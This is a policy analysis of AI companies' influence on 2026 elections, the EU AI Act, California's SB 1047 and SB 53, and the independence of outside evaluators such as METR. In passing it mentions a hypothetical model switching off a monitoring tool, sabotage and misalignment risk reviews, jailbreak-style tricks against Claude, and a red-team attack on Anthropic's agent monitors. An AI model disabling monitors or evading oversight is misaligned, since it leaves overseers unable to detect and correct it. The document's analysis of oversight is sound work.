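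### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also funded campaigns in the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts but may not give money directly to candidates. The two networks that led the spending were Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, and Public First, which wants stricter rules. Leading the Future's main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave about $40 million to groups tied to Public First, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), although The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education. Meta and Google have backed other funds, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

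NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these results for the two networks, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

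*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives lower totals because it counts only the independent spending that groups report to the Federal Election Commission. By that measure, industry-friendly groups spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. But contributions from wealthy individuals favour the industry. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Some of that money went to Leading the Future, so the totals overlap.

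Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, since many of its candidates held safe seats. Heavy spending often failed to win contested races. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary even though his side spent more. In South Carolina, a Republican state, a fund linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million to support Senator Darline Graham, who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the largest bet by AI super PACs in the general election.

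AI super PACs had become more cautious, a change that *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links to a backlash in both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's figures. Leading the Future, one of these super PACs, had also passed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If so, public records don't fully show who paid for what.

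The elections don't settle how much campaign money matters. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes, outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses in a national landslide that would have defeated many candidates no matter how much AI companies spent. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but people can care about an issue and still vote for the party they always support.

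Campaign money can also influence AI legislation without changing who wins an election. If a legislator sees what happened to Bores and quietly drops an AI bill, no election result will show it. But Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress, which should reassure legislators who want to write similar laws.

Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that a law overriding state rules will become far less likely, but that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. The industry's spending has evidently not produced a friendly Congress, though opponents of new rules can still block them.

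### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Governments and the European Parliament later added duties for general-purpose models, which companies tried to limit. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, according to documents *TIME* published the following year. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies also sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power for the strictest duties. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, which was close to what the French company Mistral wanted.

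The companies got only part of what they wanted from the EU's AI Act. The final law, which took effect in stages from August 2024, imposes binding duties on developers of all general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must also test for and reduce serious risks. Open-source models below that level are exempt from some of the paperwork. This exemption helps companies such as Mistral compete with the American leaders, so it does not fit the theory that regulation protects the largest firms.

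Companies, academics and civil society groups then helped draft a code of practice setting out how developers could meet their duties. According to the AI Accountability Lab study, which cites critics of the code, each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional.

The next change was the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed to delay the high-risk rules. The final version took effect on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It moved the two main deadlines for high-risk systems:

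| | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products such as machinery and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The Omnibus gave the businesses that build and use high-risk systems more time to comply, which left people whom those systems might harm without some protection for more than a year. Frontier developers gained less, because the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. The Omnibus also made the rules stricter in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude images of people.

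Of the three cases, the delay comes closest to meeting Carpenter's standard of proof. The AI Act's stated aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights provides an account of the public interest. The policy then moved away from that protection, as companies had openly requested. The Commission changed its position within a few months, which makes the companies' influence more plausible.

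It is still unproven that the companies' letter caused the delay. The Commission said, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. European governments were worried about falling behind economically, and the American government was criticising EU technology rules. Any of these might have led to a delay without the letter. It is also unclear how much the delay harmed the public, because rules that nobody knows how to follow may protect few people. Elected legislators approved the delay, which makes capture less likely than if an agency had granted it alone.

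### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of the state.

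In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047, objecting to a proposed new state agency and to letting the state sue over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Legislators removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

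A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the legislature's final vote. The two texts differ as follows:

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
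| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, rising to 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the first penalty for a model that cost $500 million in computing to train could have reached $50 million. The maximum for a single violation under SB 53 is $1 million. All the large developers gained from the change. Anthropic and several rivals already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study expected something similar, that companies would want the law to codify their existing practices. But SB 53's exemption for smaller companies makes the law poor evidence of a plan to exclude competitors.

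SB 53 is stricter than having no law, because it lets the state punish a company that breaks its published promises, and it protects employees who report dangers. But it is much weaker than SB 1047. Whether the companies weakened California's rules therefore depends on whether SB 1047 would otherwise have become law.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto is somewhat suspicious. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 also covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue. It is hard to see why he accepted these limits after objecting to similar ones in SB 1047. One explanation may be that narrow scope matters less in a law that mainly requires companies to publish information, because officials can learn from that information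 and extend the law later.

Carpenter's standard also requires an account of the public interest, and experts disagreed about whether SB 1047 would have served it. Some academics and members of Congress opposed the bill as a threat to open research, and their objections may have influenced Newsom as much as the companies' did. The companies clearly intended to stop the bill, but nobody has shown that they changed his decision. The case for capture is even weaker for the amendments Anthropic requested because they never became law, although the link between the request and the change is much clearer.

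In mid-2025, a draft of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but legislators deleted that requirement before the final vote. This smaller change would be easier to investigate because little time passed between the two drafts. Letters and meeting records from those weeks could show who asked for the deletion and what reasons they gave.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The draft would create duties that federal law doesn't yet impose, including outside evaluations of frontier models, though evaluators would not need a licence. It also limits the government's power to act on the results, because a judge could halt a model only if officials showed that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

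*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates called Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Sacks and other critics accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to hurt its competitors, whereas the safety advocates think it is seeking weak ones. Both can find support in the draft, which would add costs for frontier developers compared with the present lack of a federal law, but would give the government less power than the rival bill. Its effect in California would depend on the wording that Anthropic has promised to change. Californians would be better protected if Congress replaced SB 53 with stronger duties, but they would lose protection if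 it overrode state laws on subjects that the federal bill ignored.

The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted, which is usually the hardest thing to establish. It is not yet evidence of capture under Carpenter's standard, because no policy has changed. If Congress passed it unaltered, Anthropic and its large rivals would gain a single set of federal rules and a high bar for government-ordered shutdowns, and organisations that evaluate models would gain customers. The election has made passage in that form less likely. National Law Review notes that Democratic proposals generally let states go further than federal law, and that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the responsible committee, wants independent audits before release.

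Anthropic offered to rewrite the wording on state laws only after outsiders had read the draft and objected. If the draft had stayed private, members of Congress might have introduced the same wording as their own, and the public would not have known where it came from.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could learn most by comparing successive drafts of a law with what each group asked for. Suppose a company requests 20 changes to a bill and legislators make 12 of them. If consumer groups or universities asked for 10 of the same 12, the company may have made a difference to only two. Researchers would then need to know when officials first considered those two changes, and whether the company supplied the wording. They should also look at requests that failed, since a company that gets 12 changes out of 200 has far less influence than one that gets 12 out of 20.

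Such a comparison could also show whether companies made the rules stricter or weaker, if researchers marked the effect of each successful request. They could also note whether its cost would fall on the company itself or mainly on others. Requests for duties that only large developers can afford would support Stigler's theory, while requests for narrower duties, longer deadlines and smaller penalties for everyone would suggest corrosive capture.

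Market entry would provide a separate test. If SB 53 protects incumbents, the number of new companies reaching the frontier should fall after it took effect, relative to similar places without such a law. Companies might also hold their revenue just below the law's $500 million threshold to avoid the full duties. But very few companies compete at the frontier. If three entered in the two years before a law and two in the two years after, the difference could easily be due to chance or rising computing costs. These tests would work better for rules that cover thousands of businesses, such as the EU's rules on AI in hiring, but the delay to those rules has postponed that evidence as well.

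A fall in competition would not be enough on its own. Macedoni and Weinberger found that small firms close more often as an industry's regulation increases, but they accept that this doesn't prove regulation caused the closures. Even if it did, the public might still be better off if the firms that closed had been selling dangerous products.

Proof of intent will probably have to come from inside the companies. Internal messages could show whether a company that publicly warned about safety privately discussed how to burden a competitor, or whether a company that complained about unworkable rules had already found a cheap way to comply. Outsiders seldom see such messages unless a court or a legislature demands them. Democrats will have subpoena power when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and National Law Review expects them to request documents from AI developers early in the year.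 Most of the planned inquiries concern safety incidents and business practices, so the companies' lobbying records may stay private unless a committee asks for them.

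## Whether those who test AI models are independent of the companies

Most plans for overseeing frontier AI rely on outside testers. Examples include the audits that California's legislators cut from SB 53, the evaluations in Anthropic's draft bill and the pledges companies made at the White House in September 2026. All of these would achieve little if the testers were lenient with the companies.

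Independence is hard to observe because a tester who finds nothing wrong may be biased, careless or correct. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on a tester's circumstances as well as on the tester, and examines who controls the computers, data, funding and access to models. Most of the dispute in AI is about who pays the testers, who chooses them, what they may see, who controls what they publish, and where their staff work before and afterwards.

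### METR's access to Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, run by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in 2023, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that its priority was the science of evaluation.

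METR's role has since grown. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

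Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms.
- In the second tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their work, and they can dispute the redactions in public.
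- In the third tier, they have employee-like access and similar rights to publish. METR works on these terms.

The right to dispute a redaction is useful even if the redacted text stays secret. Suppose METR writes three pages about a model that switched off a monitoring tool, and Anthropic removes them as a trade secret. METR can't publish the pages, but it can tell readers that Anthropic removed something that made METR more worried. A regulator would then know what to ask for. In the first tier, Anthropic could withhold approval for the whole report, and outsiders might never learn that it existed.

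But Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep METR on. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

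A developer can also influence an assessment without editing the final text. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that giving a developer too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. It suggests rotating evaluators. This is harder in AI evaluation than in a large profession, because a few people have much of the experience and their replacements would need time to learn a company's systems.

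### Contractors, other assessors and a voluntary pledge

Anthropic has also announced that it is working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. It covers model evaluations, simulated attacks and tests of whether models behave as Anthropic intends. Accenture sells its services for profit, so Anthropic is presumably a paying client. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture also announced a partnership to sell Claude to businesses, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

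A paid contractor can help a company find its own mistakes, but it is a problem if the company presents the results to the public as independent. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter under which an evaluator with other significant business with a developer would not count as independent. Under this condition, Accenture's business unit would not qualify as an embedded evaluator of Anthropic. The signatories also ask developers to let evaluators speak directly to company boards, to protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, and to use several evaluators and publish their disagreements.

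OpenAI has come closer to the letter's request for several evaluators. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four assessors are harder to influence than one if their work overlaps, but if OpenAI gave each a separate subject, none could notice what another had left out.

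METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. That strengthens its bargaining position, since neither company could easily find a replacement with the same standing. But it also means a bias within METR would affect what the public hears about both companies.

Other developers have promised much less. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and the document signalled that the government would not regulate for now. NPR found that evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" because no uniform rules govern their work. A company could probably hire an evaluator, replace it after an unwelcome report, and still keep its pledge.

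In September, California Governor Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind the bills, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. A registry can exclude unqualified evaluators, but a company can still choose the most lenient one listed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

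Independence doesn't make a test accurate, and an honest evaluator may find no problems because the test was poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings in which researchers test a model.

### Government testers

Taxpayers fund government testers, so a developer can't threaten their income. But American and British testers have relied on developers to give them access to models. In November 2024 the two countries' institutes published their first joint pre-release test, which examined an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (FedScoop, *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*). The American institute had a voluntary agreement with Anthropic. The testers reported that some tricks made the model give "answers that should have been prevented". They were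 evidently free to publish an unflattering result, but this one did Anthropic little harm because other researchers had found the same weakness in AI systems generally.

Governments have an interest in how tests turn out. In February 2025 Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That task gives the center a reason to avoid findings that foreign regulators could use.

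Government testers also recruit from the companies. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and founded METR's parent organisation, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A ban on such hiring, like a long cooling-off period, would deprive the institutes of expertise they need.

Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to test it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside testers should be, and the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose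 AI models* presents the results. But the Office is part of the Commission, so political pressure could reach its testers through the Commission's leaders, who reversed their position on delaying the high-risk rules within a few months.

A government that tests AI models can also depend on other governments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines Kenya's part in a joint exercise to test AI agents. The exercise gave Kenya access to the models, but the public record doesn't show how long the access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends giving each country models and computing power directly, under written terms that last several years.

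The main arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | American and British institutes | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors | Presumably Anthropic | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the tester | Anthropic | Anthropic | The government, with the developer's consent | The law |
| What it may see | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | Less than METR | What the developer agrees to show | What it legally demands |
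| Who controls publication | METR, apart from redactions | Anthropic has more say than it has over METR | The government, within any agreed limits | The Commission |
| Staff and business ties | Former staff of frontier developers | Owner profits from selling Claude | Former staff of frontier developers | Part of the body that proposes EU laws |

### Donors who hold Anthropic shares

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It also refuses donations from the companies it evaluates and from their employees, El Destape reports. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Critics say some of the donors' wealth depends on Anthropic.

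The most widely read version of this charge came in September from Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, whose post on X drew nearly 5 million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* recounts it without endorsing it. Bass traces METR's funding to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor. He says METR receives support from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations linked to Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, and Forbes later estimated the holding at up to 0.8% of the company.

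At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. If a damning METR report lowered the share price by 1%, the donors would lose about $77 million on such a stake, slightly more than METR raised in those six months.

Moskovitz answered that the couple's foundation holds all the shares and that they bring the couple no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. These replies weaken the charge of personal profit but matter less to the question of influence, because a foundation with more valuable shares can give more money away, and people who run foundations usually care about that.

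METR has other donors, so it could more easily survive losing one. El Destape names the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, along with organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has paid for much research on AI safety. But these donors can still have ties to AI companies. Eric Schmidt, a founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

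The donors' shares could change a report only if a donor wanted a softer one, METR's staff knew or guessed this, and the staff acted on it. Nobody has produced evidence of any of these steps. That isn't fully reassuring, because in Laffont and Tirole's model a future benefit can influence an overseer even if nobody mentions it.

### Friends, access and job offers

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, traces connections among AI companies, their investors, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and finds the same names recurring. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member, had worked at OpenAI, at a university research centre that received effective altruist money, and at a charity in the same movement.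 Protos quotes a commenter who adds that Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had funded the charities that paid for checks on oil companies. He cites METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which tells staff to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust an assessment materially less. METR wrote that test for staff who work on an assessment, and Bak-Coleman extends it to donors and friends. The extension seems fair, because readers who distrust a source of money will distrust it regardless of which section of a policy covers it.

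The ties he describes resemble cultural capture, James Kwak's term for overseers who absorb the outlook of people they know and admire. These ties could make METR either a stricter or a more lenient tester. Many people in this circle believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, which may make them more alert to danger than an outsider would be. But they may also give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, because its founders share their fears. Bak-Coleman, for his part, describes claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity as those of a crank, and someone who thinks so will see less value in METR's expertise.

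Developers can probably influence evaluators more by controlling access to their models than by providing money. Suppose a nonprofit has secure funding for three years and evaluates four developers. If one developer shuts it out after a harsh report, it can evaluate only the other three. If they do the same, it has nothing to evaluate, even though it still has funding. Developers also subsidize METR in kind by giving it free use of their models, measured in units of text called tokens. NDTV reports that METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

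The most specific charge concerns METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that, according to METR's own disclosures, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment. Disclosing the talks warned readers, but the evaluator still had a reason to please a possible employer. METR could have removed that reason by taking the person off the project.

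### What AEF-1 requires and what it misses

METR answered "No" to the question in its published checklist about whether anyone on the team also worked for Anthropic. The answer was accurate because the question covered current jobs, not possible future ones. The checklist comes from AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes the forum as a network that Transluce founded and chairs.

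AEF-1 has three main requirements for independence. The AI system's provider must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings, and state whether its staff also work for the provider or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard, according to the forum's open letter.

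Bak-Coleman finds five gaps:

- *Past and future jobs.* An evaluator could have left the company last month, finished a consulting contract or be waiting for an offer. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of its models.
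- *Control by a competitor.* OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking the rule on control, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over it.
- *Relatives and friends.* No question on the checklist would reveal that an evaluator had given company shares to a sister.
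- *Future access.* The standard does not deal with an evaluator's fear that the company won't invite it back.
- *Donors.* A donor to an evaluator can own part of an AI company without the evaluator having to disclose it.

A conflict of interest doesn't always favour the company being tested. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, for example, would, if anything, give Goodfire a reason to treat OpenAI harshly.

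Medicine and scientific publishing have stricter rules for several of these situations. The journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. When two American heart associations write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but not vote. AEF-1 could borrow both rules. A four-year disclosure rule would add almost no burden, and evaluators would not lose much of their expertise as they would under a four-year ban on former employees.

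Bak-Coleman sometimes claims more than his examples show. He writes that the standard disguises evaluations that companies have clearly captured, but he doesn't identify a finding that anyone changed because of a tie to a company. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could also cover cases that its specific questions miss, and METR did disclose the job talks. But the checklist relies on evaluators to notice their own conflicts, so it will work best for evaluators who are already careful about them.

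Evaluators helped write the standard for judging their own independence, which may explain some of its leniency. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the standard's authors, and the open letter gives their employers as Transluce, METR and SecureBio. New professions often begin this way because nobody else knows the work, but a rule about recent jobs would have affected several colleagues of the standard's authors.

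### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's ties might influence it, but its reports have become more critical over time than a captured evaluator's reports probably would have.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important.

Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not. In March 2026, METR produced two documents, one on Anthropic's original report about Claude Opus 4.6 and one on a revised version. METR (2026) published both with an account of the differences, so outsiders can see how its opinion changed after it talked to the company.

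The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR wrote in its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated. In March, METR had reported that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

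On October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the six embedded staff, METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers don't want) posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and said that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

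A company that controlled its evaluator would probably not have wanted that last sentence. Still, the review accepted the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic's business, and criticism of a company's reasoning hurts it less than a finding that a model is too dangerous to use. METR may be right to agree, but outsiders can't tell from the October review whether it would publish the more damaging finding if one were warranted.

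### The redacted assessment of November 2026

Two weeks later METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a set of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. The reassurance in the October review rested on the models' limited abilities, so this finding weakens it.

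Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to a METR statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, because much of the hidden evidence allowed more than one interpretation.

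Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but whatever would help a dangerous rival would also help a commercial one, so outsiders can't tell from a redaction which reason was behind it.

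Much less had been redacted from METR's May report on four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted information important to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject, since methods for speeding up research are among the most valuable things a developer owns.

The November redactions don't show how the new terms for embedded evaluators will work. McCandlish described the investigation as separate from that arrangement, and METR had accepted that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. The embedded evaluators' agreement is stronger because it allows only narrowly defined redactions. If Anthropic later removes as much from their reports, that limit will have had little effect.

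It is also unclear whether the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic. It was embarrassing because the company's chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors might be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. There is better evidence that METR based its conclusion on the data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so what they saw inside Anthropic seems to have changed their minds.

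### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An embedded evaluator learns much from employees, who know which questions to ask and which documents exist. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

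The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who is allowed to speak to METR might still send it a document that he isn't allowed to share. Even then, other employees may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. If 20 people know about a problem and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it, METR has about an 88% chance of hearing of it. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 2%, METR's chance falls to about 33%, even if OpenAI doesn't deny it access to any files.

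OpenAI continued its relationship with METR after the dismissals, naming it as an embedded assessor the following month. The dismissals also complicate the usual fear about the revolving door between testers and developers. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at the British government's institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. The move evidently didn't make them compliant, and their time as testers may have given them the habit of talking to outsiders.

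### What would settle the question

A direct test would compare evaluators chosen by the developer with those chosen by somebody else. Suppose a government assigned a second evaluator to each of 20 models, with the same access and time as the first. If the developers' evaluators reported serious problems in 4 models and the government's in 10, leniency would be a likely explanation, provided the two groups were equally skilled. If both reported problems in the same 8, the worry about who chooses the evaluators would look exaggerated. The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose could produce this evidence as a by-product, because the fund, rather than the developers, would assign evaluators.

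Redactions are easier to check, because a government expert with the right security clearance could read METR's full November assessment and judge how many of Anthropic's deletions protected real secrets. The expert could also say, without publishing the deleted evidence, whether it supported METR's conclusions.

Records of how developers treat evaluators after harsh reports would show whether the fear of losing access is justified. Developers could publish each evaluator's terms, the length of its contract and the reason it ended. METR's independence would be much more credible if Anthropic renewed its access after a METR finding delayed a profitable model. If evaluators tend to lose access within a few months of their most critical work, others will conclude that harsh reports put their own access at risk.

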